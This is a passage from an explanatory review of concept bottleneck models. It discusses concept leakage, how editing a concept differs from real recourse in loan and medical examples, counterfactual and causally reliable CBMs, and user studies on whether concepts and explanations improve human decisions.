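L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

Adding it reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% figure counts an order as harmful even if it increases the loss only slightly, and the average increase was small. It also doesn't mean that corrections harmed 91.2% of the birds. But an average over all the photographs can hide large errors in individual cases, and a radiologist deals with cases one at a time. A more useful figure for her would be how often a correct edit turns a right grade into a wrong one.

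In the example above, the edit did harm because Z stayed the same. Marcou and colleagues address this with a model that learns how the concepts and the unnamed numbers vary together. When an expert corrects a concept, the model also updates the unnamed numbers that depend on it. With 22 bird concepts, correcting all of them raised accuracy from 68.2% to more than 90%, which is higher than the linear formula achieved with the true concepts alone.

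With 500 unnamed numbers and no L_int, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy, because the label predictor had learned to rely on the unnamed numbers. When L_int was added, the model responded strongly to corrections. These results are averages over random corrections, so they don't show how often a single correction does harm.

### Is a leaky model less interpretable?

Researchers have measured the extra information in concept representations, its effect on accuracy and the harm that some edits cause. The claim that this leakage makes a model "uninterpretable" is harder to assess. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that nobody can test the claim without first defining interpretability, and that leaky models can do as well as strict ones on the usual measures, such as concept accuracy and the label predictor's weights.

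The objection is fair, but those measures can miss what critics of leakage worry about. A model's score for bone spurs can detect them accurately and also carry information about the grade. Comparing the five largest weights also ignores the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The leaky bird model's accuracy was 26 percentage points higher than the strict one's, so information beyond the strict model's 22 concept values must have decided many of its predictions. A user who looked only at the concepts would not know which predictions those were.

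Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either if its concept list is incomplete. This seems to confuse the model's prediction with the bird's actual species. An incomplete list can't fully account for the species, but a strict model's label predictor receives only the concept values, so they fully account for its prediction, even when it is wrong. Letting the predictor use other information makes the prediction more accurate, but the concepts then explain only part of it. He is right that a partial explanation can still be useful, as long as the user knows it is partial.

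One testable definition is that a person who sees only the concept values and their weights can predict the model's output. Developers could also replace the unnamed numbers with their averages and report how many predictions change. If few change, a radiologist has good reason to treat the listed findings as the main basis for the grade.

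## Is editing a concept the same as changing one's situation?

Suppose a lender's concept bottleneck model detects "high debt" in an applicant's bank transactions. A loan officer can set that concept to "no" and see whether the model would then approve the loan. The applicant can pay off the debt and apply again. The officer's test and the new application can give different results because of several things that happen outside the label predictor, even though the label predictor should receive a list of concepts without high debt in both cases.

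In a CBM with concept detector g and label predictor h, a concept edit leaves the input x alone. It takes the detected values ĉ = g(x), sets concept k to a chosen value v, and runs h again:

edited prediction = h(ĉ with ĉₖ = v).

Recourse changes the person's circumstances. These produce a new input x′, which the detector has to read from scratch:

prediction after acting = h(g(x′)).

A concept edit in a standard CBM resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Karimi and colleagues write as x + δ in their survey, because it changes one value and holds the rest fixed. A real action may change other values too. Concepts also add a step that ordinary recourse doesn't have. When an applicant pays off a debt, a lender that records debt as a number can enter the new figure, but a lender that uses a concept detector needs the detector's output to change.

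Skirzyński and colleagues describe an operation, "manipulation", that falls between editing a concept and changing one's situation. Someone edits the raw input so that the detector picks up a concept, for example by digitally enhancing the dots in a photograph of a skin lesion. This tests the detector as well as the label predictor, but the patient's skin stays the same. Their robot and Sudoku experiments tested only "confirmation", their term for correcting a detected concept.

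### An invented loan

The following model is invented. Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the lender approves a score of 0.5 or more:

score = 2 × stable income − 2 × high debt − 1 × short history.

The detector reports all three concepts for an applicant, but "short history" is a mistake.

| What happens | Stable income | High debt | Short history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
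| The model runs on the original data | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Refused |
| The officer corrects the history | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| The officer also sets high debt to 0, as a what-if | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Approved |
| The applicant repays the debt, and the detector registers it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Approved |
| The applicant repays the debt, but the detector still outputs 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | Refused |
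| The applicant repays it by moving to better-paid but irregular work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| The applicant repays it from savings, and the low balance reduces the income reading | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Refused |

Correcting the history makes the model's description of the applicant more accurate, while setting high debt to 0 makes it less accurate because the applicant still owes the money. The label predictor processes both edits the same way, so the officer has to keep track of which values are corrections and which are hypothetical. A lender could reasonably approve someone based on a correction, but not based on a hypothetical value.

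The detector could produce the reading of 0.8 if it uses a year of transactions, most of them from before the repayment. With the history corrected, the applicant needs a debt reading of 0.75 or less, so waiting a few months might be enough. The officer's what-if wouldn't show this, because it sets the reading directly to 0.

A correction also applies only to the officer's current case. When the applicant returns, the detector reads the new transactions and may make the same mistake about the history. If it also outputs 0.8 for debt, the score is 2 − 1.6 − 1 = −0.6. The applicant is then further from approval than the officer's first correction suggested, despite having repaid the debt. A lender could partly prevent this by storing the correction with the applicant's record.

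### When the two agree

An edit gives the same prediction as a real change if the lender keeps the same model and four conditions hold:

- The person can take an action that gives the concept the edited value.
- The edit includes every other concept that the action would change.
- The detector outputs the new concept values when it reads the new input.
- The numbers passed to the label predictor carry no information beyond those values.

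Under these conditions, g(x′) equals the edited list of numbers, so h returns the same prediction for both. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since in the loan example a debt reading of 0.3 differs from the officer's 0 but still leads to approval.

The easiest condition to overlook is whether the person can act, because every concept is equally easy to edit. An officer can remove the concept "short credit history" with one click, but an applicant whose history is short may have to wait years to lengthen it.

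Predicting an action's side effects requires causal knowledge, as in ordinary recourse. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) drops the usual assumption that no unrecorded factor influences several features. Its method uses a causal graph that marks where such factors may act to calculate bounds on an action's expected effect. If the lower bound is above the approval cutoff, the action succeeds in expectation, meaning on average, but it could still fail for a particular applicant. A lender could apply the same approach to concepts, but would first need a graph of how the concepts affect one another.

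Even when the detector classifies the new input correctly, its output can differ from the value an edit would set. If concepts are unbounded scores, an edit sets them close to the extremes of their training values, while a real change might produce a much less extreme score. Koh and colleagues suspect that this rough way of setting scores is one reason their sequential and joint bird models benefited less from corrections than the independent ones.

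Leakage can make an edit change the prediction even when it changes no concept. When Skirzyński and colleagues re-entered a model's own rounded answers, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 percentage points for the CBM with CLIP labels, but didn't change for CBMs trained on the true concepts or on the annotators' list. A person who does nothing keeps the same data and gets the same prediction, so this drop comes entirely from the editing procedure. Developers can easily run the same check before using edits to answer what-if questions.

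Even if all four conditions hold, the edit and the action agree only on the *prediction*. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of a model that attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Someone could wrongly conclude that coughing less would reduce their risk of cancer. If a patient took cough medicine, the detector might well register the change and the predicted risk would fall, as the edit suggested, but the cancer would be unaffected. This is the concept version of gaming, and it could lead a doctor to miss the disease.

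### Asking the model which concepts to change

An officer who tries edits one at a time could take a long time to find a combination that changes the prediction. Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a CBM that proposes such combinations itself. It answers three kinds of question, which they illustrate with a knee X-ray showing a narrowed joint space and bone spurs:

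- **What** is the grade? The model detects both findings and predicts grade 2.
- **How** would the grade change without the spurs? A user sets that concept to "absent", and the model still predicts grade 2.
- **Why not** grade 1? The model returns a normal joint space with the spurs still present.

An ordinary CBM can be used to answer the first two questions. For the third, the new model uses two latent variables, each a list of numbers that summarises a case. It draws the first list, z, from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depend on the image. One network turns z into concepts, and the label predictor turns the concepts into a label. The model then draws the second list, z′, from a distribution that depends on z, the detected concepts, the predicted label and the label the user has requested. The same network and label predictor turn z′ into counterfactual concepts and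 a label for them.

The latent variables let the model represent how concepts occur together without handling every combination separately. With 118 yes-or-no concepts, as in the bird dataset, there are 2¹¹⁸ combinations.

Training maximises a weighted sum of several terms. One term rewards recovering the true concepts and label from z, and another rewards reaching the requested label, chosen at random for each training image, through z′. Penalties keep both distributions close to simple reference distributions and to each other. The penalty on the distance between the two distributions makes the counterfactual concepts similar to the detected ones.

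Because the model draws z′ from a distribution, it can return either the most probable counterfactual or several varied ones. Dominici and colleagues suggest that a user could choose among several treatment plans this way. They also describe a person who wants a loan and learns that saving 10% more each month would be enough to get one. These examples are illustrations, and their experiments did not involve treatments or loans.

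### How well do the proposed concepts work?

Dominici and colleagues tested the model on three image tasks: saying whether a picture of simple shapes contained a square or a heart, adding two handwritten digits, and identifying bird species. For comparison, they attached four existing counterfactual methods to ordinary CBMs. The table shows validity, the percentage of counterfactuals for which the model predicts the requested label.

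| Method | Shapes | Digits | Birds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual CBM | 100.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| VCNet | 100.0 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 94.3 |
| VAE-CF | 100.0 | 82.0 | 95.2 | 92.4 |
| C-CHVAE | 98.4 | 94.7 | 78.7 | 90.6 |
| BayCon | 100.0 | 94.6 | 66.2 | 86.9 |

These are good results for validity, which measures whether h returns the requested label for the proposed concepts. The proposed concepts never pass through an image, so a validity of 99.0% on birds doesn't show that the detector would find those concepts in a photograph of a real bird.

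The new model was also fast, taking less than a second on the shapes and a few seconds on the birds, about the same as VAE-CF and VCNet. BayCon and C-CHVAE, which search step by step, took more than a minute on the shapes and up to a few hours on the birds. An officer could therefore request a counterfactual while talking with an applicant, though the extra speed would matter little for a small loan model with three concepts.

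Another experiment tested whether the model relied on a misleading cue. The researchers linked colour to the correct answer in the shapes data, so that 85% of the pictures with a square or heart had green objects and 85% of the others had red or blue ones. They then measured each concept's *causal concept effect*, which is the causal effect of a yes-or-no concept on a classifier's output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the original form of this measure requires a way to change the concept in the input itself, or a generative model that approximates that change.

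*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the measure, in its original form, requires either changing the concept in the input itself or approximating that change with a generative model.

In an ordinary CBM with a counterfactual generator added after training, colour had an effect of 0.17, about as large as those of the shapes (0.13 to 0.16). When Dominici and colleagues trained the generator together with the CBM, the effect of colour fell to 0.02, while those of the shapes rose to between 0.18 and 0.32. They attribute this to the goal of changing as few concepts as possible, which makes the label predictor rely on the few that matter most.

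The researchers measured these effects by editing concepts, not by recolouring pictures, so the figure of 0.02 shows only that the label predictor hardly uses the concept of colour. The detector could still be more likely to report a square when the object is green, and recolouring the pictures would test this. The shapes also completely determined the right answer in this task. If a misleading cue predicted past outcomes better than the relevant concepts did, a preference for few concepts might make the model rely more on the cue.

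### Counting changes without counting their cost

Dominici and colleagues say that their counterfactuals require minimal effort from users. They measure effort by comparing the number of concepts a counterfactual changes with the smallest number needed to reach the requested class. By this measure, waiting years for a longer credit history takes as much effort as paying off a small store card. No one acted on any of the counterfactuals, and some concern birds, which can't change species by changing wing colour.

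They measure plausibility by how closely the proposed concepts match combinations that occur in the data. This can rule out impossible combinations, but it doesn't show that a given person can get from one combination to another. For example, many borrowers have a long credit history and no debt, but a 20-year-old applicant can't acquire a long credit history by next month.

The personal constraints that Budde and colleagues proposed for ordinary features would address part of this problem, because the search could then minimise the total difficulty of the changes instead of their number. The search would still not account for side effects or the detector's response.

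The model's other new function, *task-driven intervention*, produces corrections that someone could easily mistake for advice. It is for cases where an expert knows the right label but not which concepts the model misread. The expert enters the label, and the model proposes concept values to match. Dominici and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping detected concepts, entering the true label and checking how many concepts the model restored. Its concept accuracy was up to 78 percentage points higher than that of the other methods.

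The model performs the same computation when an applicant requests the outcome "approved" and receives a list of concepts to change. The expert's list is a guess about what is already true, while the applicant's describes a situation that doesn't exist yet. An officer who mistook an applicant's list for an expert's could delete a real debt from the record as if it were an error. Software that offers both functions should label them separately and require evidence before it saves a correction.

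### Counterfactuals for repairing a model

A counterfactual that no decision subject could act on may still be very useful to a developer. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) developed a method for developers in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. They state that their aim is to understand the limitations and biases of a model and its training data, rather than to change a specific prediction.

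Their method works on ordinary image networks that have no concept layer. For each concept, the user collects about 100 images that show it and 100 that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using the network's internal numbers, which gives a direction in which the concept increases. Given an image that the network has misclassified, the method looks for a small combination of these directions that would correct the prediction. It minimises

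L(y, t(b(x) + wC)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂,

where b is the lower part of the network, t is the upper part, C contains the concept directions and w says how much of each to add or remove. The loss L is small when the network predicts the correct label y, and the other two terms keep the changes few and small. Limits on w prevent the method from adding a concept that is already present, removing one that is absent, or adding more of it than any training image showed.

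Abid and colleagues tested whether the method finds real faults by planting them in 20 networks trained to recognise five kinds of animal. In each network's training images, one animal always appeared with the same unrelated concept. For one network, for example, every training image of a dog included snow, and the network then misclassified dogs in other settings. On average, the planted concept was among the method's top three for 95% of the misclassified images, compared with 73% for an earlier method. The figure was only 4% for networks trained without the planted fault, so the method wasn't simply picking out whatever was missing from the picture.

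The medical tests show why such a counterfactual shouldn't go to a patient. A network for diagnosing skin conditions was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin, but only 24 on dark skin. In testing, it misclassified 24 dark-skin images of this condition, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the diagnosis. A developer can respond by collecting more images of dark skin, but the same output would be useless and insulting to a patient.

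Other results from the skin network do suggest an action someone could take. The method found that one photograph was too blurred and another was taken too far from the skin, so a nurse could retake them. Like manipulation, retaking a photograph changes the input without changing the patient, but the new input is a more accurate record. Changing one's circumstances or correcting a concept by hand would be the wrong response to a bad photograph.

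Abid and colleagues had a dermatologist and a cardiologist check whether the explanations made clinical sense, but left user studies for future work. The experiments give strong evidence that the method can identify planted faults, but they don't show how much it helps developers repair real ones.

### Letting one edit change other concepts

Causally reliable CBMs are designed to make concept edits more like real changes by also updating the concepts that the edited one influences. The model computes most concepts as weighted sums of their direct causes, and another network calculates the weights separately for each input. Editing a concept does not change its causes.

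The researchers tested this with face photographs and an invented casting decision. A biased hiring manager's idea of "qualified" depended on whether an actor was attractive, and the role also required a pointy nose. If a user fixes "qualified" at one value, attractiveness should no longer affect who gets the job. Its effect fell to zero in the causally reliable model, but rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in an ordinary CBM with a linear label predictor, because attractiveness had its own direct link to the decision there.

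This is useful for checking or removing a biased path inside a model. Whether an edit also predicts what would happen in the world depends on the graph. The researchers' automated procedure first searches the data for links, then asks a language model to settle the direction of any that remain unclear. They compared the results with known graphs:

| Known graph | True links | Mistakes in the learned graph | Mistakes if every concept directly causes the label |
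|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Sachs (cell proteins) | 17 | 7 | 23 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 10 | 78 |
| Insurance | 52 | 18 | 74 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 22 | 117 |

The learned graphs were much better than the structure of an ordinary CBM, but most still contained many mistakes. Label accuracy was similar with the learned and true graphs, so a developer can't rely on it to detect wrong links. Wrong links matter more for recourse, because someone may spend a year acting on one.

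The researchers don't claim to recover the true equations behind the data, and they leave counterfactual queries for future work. Recourse needs answers to such queries because it depends on what would happen to a particular applicant, given everything already known about them. A general question about intervention is instead about what happens on average when someone sets a concept to a new value.

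The paper also treats replacing a wrong concept value with the true one as a special case of a causal intervention. But corrections and actions should affect related concepts differently. Suppose that unstable income often leads to debt. If an officer discovers that an applicant never had high debt, that is some evidence that their income is stable, so the model should revise an uncertain prediction about income. If the applicant pays off a real debt, their past income doesn't become any steadier. A correction should therefore update both the causes and the effects of a concept, whereas an action should update only its effects. A model that handles both needs the user to specify which one they mean.

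### Changing a patient's record is not treatment

Doctors choose treatments by comparing their likely effects, so medicine is a natural use for what-if predictions. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (Li, Mamouei and colleagues, 2022) applies a *partial concept bottleneck* to the health records of 1,975,630 UK patients to predict whether a patient will develop heart failure within five years. The model's label predictor takes a few named concepts and a short code of unnamed yes-or-no features that sorts patients into groups. A doctor can change a named concept without changing the code.

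The model was almost as accurate as a standard network. In the whole-population experiment, it ranked a random patient who developed heart failure above a random patient who didn't 95% of the time, compared with 96% for the standard network. Among patients with coronary heart disease, the figures were 87% and 90%.

Despite the paper's title, none of the concepts in these experiments was a treatment. The first experiment used diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), high blood pressure and diabetes. The second used the time since a diagnosis of coronary heart disease and the number of hospital and GP visits a year. For one group of patients, changing the number of visits from at most two a year to between eight and twelve lowered the predicted risk by 13%.

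Li and colleagues acknowledge that how often a patient is admitted to hospital doesn't cause heart failure. They still call the edit a counterfactual "from the model's perspective", because only the named concept changes. That fairly describes what the label predictor does, but it gives a doctor no reason to schedule more appointments. Patients who attend regularly may differ from those who don't in many ways that the group code doesn't capture.

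To keep the edits plausible, the researchers considered only values that occurred often enough among patients in the same group. They also compared the model's estimated risk ratios with the ratios observed in the data. This comparison can confirm that the model has learned how visits and heart failure are associated, but it can't show what would happen if a doctor changed the number of visits, because the observed ratios reflect the same differences between patients.

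Another problem is that the model counts a patient as having atrial fibrillation if the diagnosis appears anywhere in their earlier records. A doctor can set this concept to "no" on the screen, but successful treatment wouldn't remove the old diagnosis from the record. The edit therefore compares the patient with similar people who never had the diagnosis, and doesn't show whether treatment would help.

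Li and colleagues suggest that physicians could use such a model to compare actions and choose the most beneficial one. The concepts would then have to include the treatments themselves, and the researchers would need a randomised trial, or observational data with good adjustment for why some patients received a treatment and others didn't. The present results support using the model to identify high-risk patients and to suggest questions for such a study.

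### Has anyone tested concept-level recourse?

Concept-level recourse would recommend actions, such as "reduce your debt" or "build a steadier income", in terms of concepts that a model detects in raw data. No study appears to have tested it on people or real decisions.

The closest work starts from actions instead of detected concepts. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) argues that precise changes to individual features often don't correspond to what people do. It proposes three forms of recourse stated as high-level actions. Its hypothetical examples include changing one's diet to reach a healthy waist-to-hip ratio and taking steps to qualify for a job as a junior AI research engineer. One action can change several features at once, so this approach accounts for some side effects directly. The approach relies on expert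 knowledge of what each action involves, and the paper doesn't test whether a concept detector would detect the result.

A lender could run a first test on its existing records by finding borrowers who applied twice and paid off a large debt in between. For each borrower, it would set "high debt" to 0 in the first application and compare the edited prediction with the model's prediction for the second. If the two often differed, the lender could check whether the model still detected high debt in the second application or whether other concepts had also changed.

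Such a test would cover only people who managed to repay, so it couldn't show how many others would be able to. To find out, the lender would have to give concept-level advice to a random selection of refused applicants and follow them until they reapplied. It should also record what they spent to follow the advice and whether those who got a loan repaid it.

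## Do people decide better with concepts and explanations?

The third part of the convergence claim is that people who see concepts or explanations should decide better than people who see only the prediction. A fair test needs one group that works without help and another that sees only the model's predicted label. A good label improves most people's decisions by itself, so without the second group, researchers could attribute the label's effect to the explanation. The test must also include cases the model gets wrong, because an explanation that merely makes people follow the model looks useful whenever the model is right. Finally, researchers have to measure the decisions themselves, because people can like an explanation or feel that they understand it and still decide no better.

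Few experiments meet all four conditions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two that do, with 705 participants in total.

### Emails and sparrows

In the first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar sparrows by species. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. It used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. Participants got one of four levels of help and no feedback on their answers. The table shows how often they were right.

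| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Both concept groups did significantly better than the unaided group in each experiment. However, concepts did not significantly beat the label alone in either full sample, whether or not people could edit them. In the sparrow experiment, the label-only group did not significantly outperform the unaided group, but this doesn't show that concepts are better than labels, because the direct comparison between them found no significant difference.

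The results were more mixed on items the model got wrong. With emails, people who saw only the label got 55% of these items right, while those who also saw fixed concepts got 68% right, a significant difference. The second group did about as well as unaided people, so the concepts seem to have protected them from being misled by the label. Editable concepts had no significant advantage over the label alone on these items.

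With sparrows, the benefit came from the images the model got right. Unaided people classified 74% of these correctly, compared with 85% for the label-only group and about 90% for each of the two concept groups. On the images the model got wrong, the editable-concept group was right 60% of the time, and the published averages imply roughly 70% for unaided people, 55% for the label-only group and 50% for the fixed-concept group. None of these differences was significant, and they don't suggest that seeing the concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes.

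People with concepts were slightly more accurate than the model (80%), which is unusual. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

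The email experiment may not be a real exception, because the researchers deliberately showed people more of the model's errors than they would normally see. The model was right 92.3% of the time on its full test set. At that accuracy, people with fixed concepts would have been right about 85% of the time if they had responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, so they would have done better by always following the model. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose many of the emails for their difficulty.

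### The people who never edited

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). Counting everyone who could edit, participants in the sparrow task changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. In the email task, where it is harder to tell whether a concept is present, they changed 22% and 9%. Most detection errors therefore remained, unlike in simulations where a program corrects every concept it is asked about.

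When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, accuracy with editable sparrow concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But this removes the least active people from one group and keeps their counterparts in the other. The comparison is therefore no longer randomized, and some of the difference may come from motivation.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out the same kind of people produced no comparable improvement with emails. That is a weak defence, since effort may matter more when the task is unfamiliar. Their comparison between images is better evidence. Participants were right on 88% of the images where they edited a concept and 79% of the others, and the difference remained after the analysis adjusted for differences between people and between images.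 Even so, people may edit concepts for the birds they happen to understand. A future study could settle this by requiring one randomly chosen group to check every concept.

In the sparrow experiment, the researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. The unaided people who remained were probably more attentive than average, so the experiment may understate how much the model helped.

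One bird concept also seems to have had a misleading name. Its detector was trained on an attribute for a *brown crown*, but participants saw it labelled "crested head" and defined as having a small tuft of feathers. Anyone who edited the concept by that definition was correcting a property the detector was not trained to detect.

Concepts may also affect trust. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could see but not edit the concepts seemed less likely to accept a correct label when more concepts were wrongly detected, but people who could edit them showed almost no such tendency. Average trust ratings were similar across the groups that had help from the model. However, fewer of the people who did edit concepts were convinced that the model could outperform a human novice, perhaps because they had looked closely at its mistakes.

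### Card players and dermatologists

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had already tested CBMs on much smaller groups. In their lay study, 104 people each played 15 games of blackjack. From the second game on, a CBM read the cards and suggested a move. Half the players had a model that chose the best move for 99% of test hands, and the other half had one that did so for 81%.

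Each half had four groups of 13. One group saw only the suggested move, another also saw concepts such as the value of their hand, a third could edit the concepts as well, and the fourth could edit them and also saw heatmaps. Seeing concepts raised players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. The overall difference was significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but would not have been in the more usual two-sided test. Editing brought no significant improvement, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so.

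The study of laypeople had no group that played without the AI's help. Furby and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy with the AI switched off, but that figure comes from each player's first game, so later gains could reflect practice as well as the AI's help. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the game for making players edit yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider.

The expert study is closer to real use. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs and decided whether the patient had melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten, and the participants were right on 78.3% on average. Everyone could see and edit the concepts. Without a group that worked unaided or saw only the model's label, the study can't show whether concepts made the participants more accurate.

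Seven of the twelve experts made 93 edits in total, but only 14 changed the model's prediction. People who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

Participants' diagnoses matched the model's first prediction on 65.6% of the images where they edited concepts, compared with 81.8% where they didn't. Since the model was 70% accurate, Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped people trust it to the right degree. But the doctors could equally have edited the concepts because they already disagreed with the model.

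### Do feature explanations improve decisions?

Feature attributions have been studied much more, and the results depend on the material. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which explanations improved performance overall and helped more with text than with tables. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes earlier experiments, and its result is consistent with this. When people had to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably made them more accurate than the AI's prediction alone.

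Heatmaps have also helped experts. Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave some domain experts an AI's predictions with heatmaps and others the predictions alone. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heatmaps. Heatmaps probably help because they show experts where to check for themselves, as highlighted words do for someone judging a text.

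A loan officer who reads that income contributed +0.2 to a score has nothing comparable to check. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 lay people played loan officers and decided on eight applications each. Some worked alone, some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and others also saw one of four types of explanation. Neither feature-based explanations (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) significantly improved accuracy at the study's strict threshold of 0.01.

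A follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals may have helped when the AI was wrong. They raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 for cases where the AI was right. Cau and Spano take the adjustment as a sign that counterfactuals can confuse people when the AI is right. But if the analysis used wrong predictions as its baseline, as seems likely, counterfactuals had almost no effect when the AI was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature-based explanations, so a survey of understanding alone could have favoured the less useful type.

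*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested SHAP explanations on 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median, given 20 facts such as age and education. The study scored their estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

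| Help from the model | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| SHAP evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and SHAP evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| SHAP evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not significant, so the study doesn't show that SHAP made decisions worse, but SHAP did make them slower. People who had any help from the model also named fewer of the facts when describing how they had decided, which may mean they left some of the thinking to the AI.

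The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues looks more favourable to explanations, because people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave one. But those gains are relative to people working alone, not to people who saw only the AI's answer. The comparison is also exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Since the analysis covers only generative AI, it provides little evidence about SHAP scores for a credit model.

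### When trust gets in the way

An explanation can encourage *over-reliance*, where a person accepts a wrong recommendation, or fail to correct *under-reliance*, where a person rejects a correct one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied how both depend on how much a person trusts the AI at that moment. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

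When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, those with high trust in it accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Those with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The researchers then had the AI add a few sentences supporting its answer when trust was low, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was high. The supporting sentences reduced under-reliance in low-trust cases by 13–31%, and the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance in high-trust cases by 10–23%. Both made final decisions more accurate. Showing the supporting text every time was less useful and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate overall. The same explanation can therefore help or harm depending on when a person sees it, which may be one reason studies that always show explanations have conflicting results.

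Making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance in the science task, without any explanation. People take longer to decide when they have more to read, so studies of explanations should rule out the delay itself as the cause of any improvement.

These experiments were small, with 20 doctors or 30 lay people in each group. In practice, a hospital would also need to know how much each doctor trusted the system, and the researchers couldn't infer trust accurately enough from people's behaviour. Doctors also rarely learn the correct diagnosis within seconds, as they did in these experiments.

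### Evidence without a recommendation

Another way to prevent over-reliance is to withhold the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed that a system should help people examine their own hypotheses, an approach it calls evaluative AI. A radiologist who suspects grade 3 arthritis would ask for the evidence for and against grade 3, then perhaps for grade 2. The system could rule out unlikely grades, but it wouldn't need to choose one.

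Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis h and a feature value xᵢ, this is

woe(h | xᵢ) = log [ P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h) ].

If old houses are three times as common among cheap houses as among others, a house's being old adds a weight of log 3 to the evidence for the hypothesis that it is cheap. A positive weight supports a hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the features are independent given the price band, a user can add up the weights for each hypothesis to compare the hypotheses.

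The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third could see the evidence on every price band. The model misjudged half of the twelve houses.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the model's choice, choice hidden | Evidence on every price band |
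|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

People made the best decisions when they saw evidence on every price band, and they took no longer. But the model was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. People made one of the two mistakes in the table on 45.8% of houses with a recommendation and 38.9% with evidence on every band. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 80% of the time, that advantage would disappear, with rates of 29.0% and 30.2%. The experiment also had no group that decided without help and none that saw only the model's label.

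Evidence can mislead people even when it comes without a recommendation. In a second experiment, where participants explained their choices, the evidence about one house all supported a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high.

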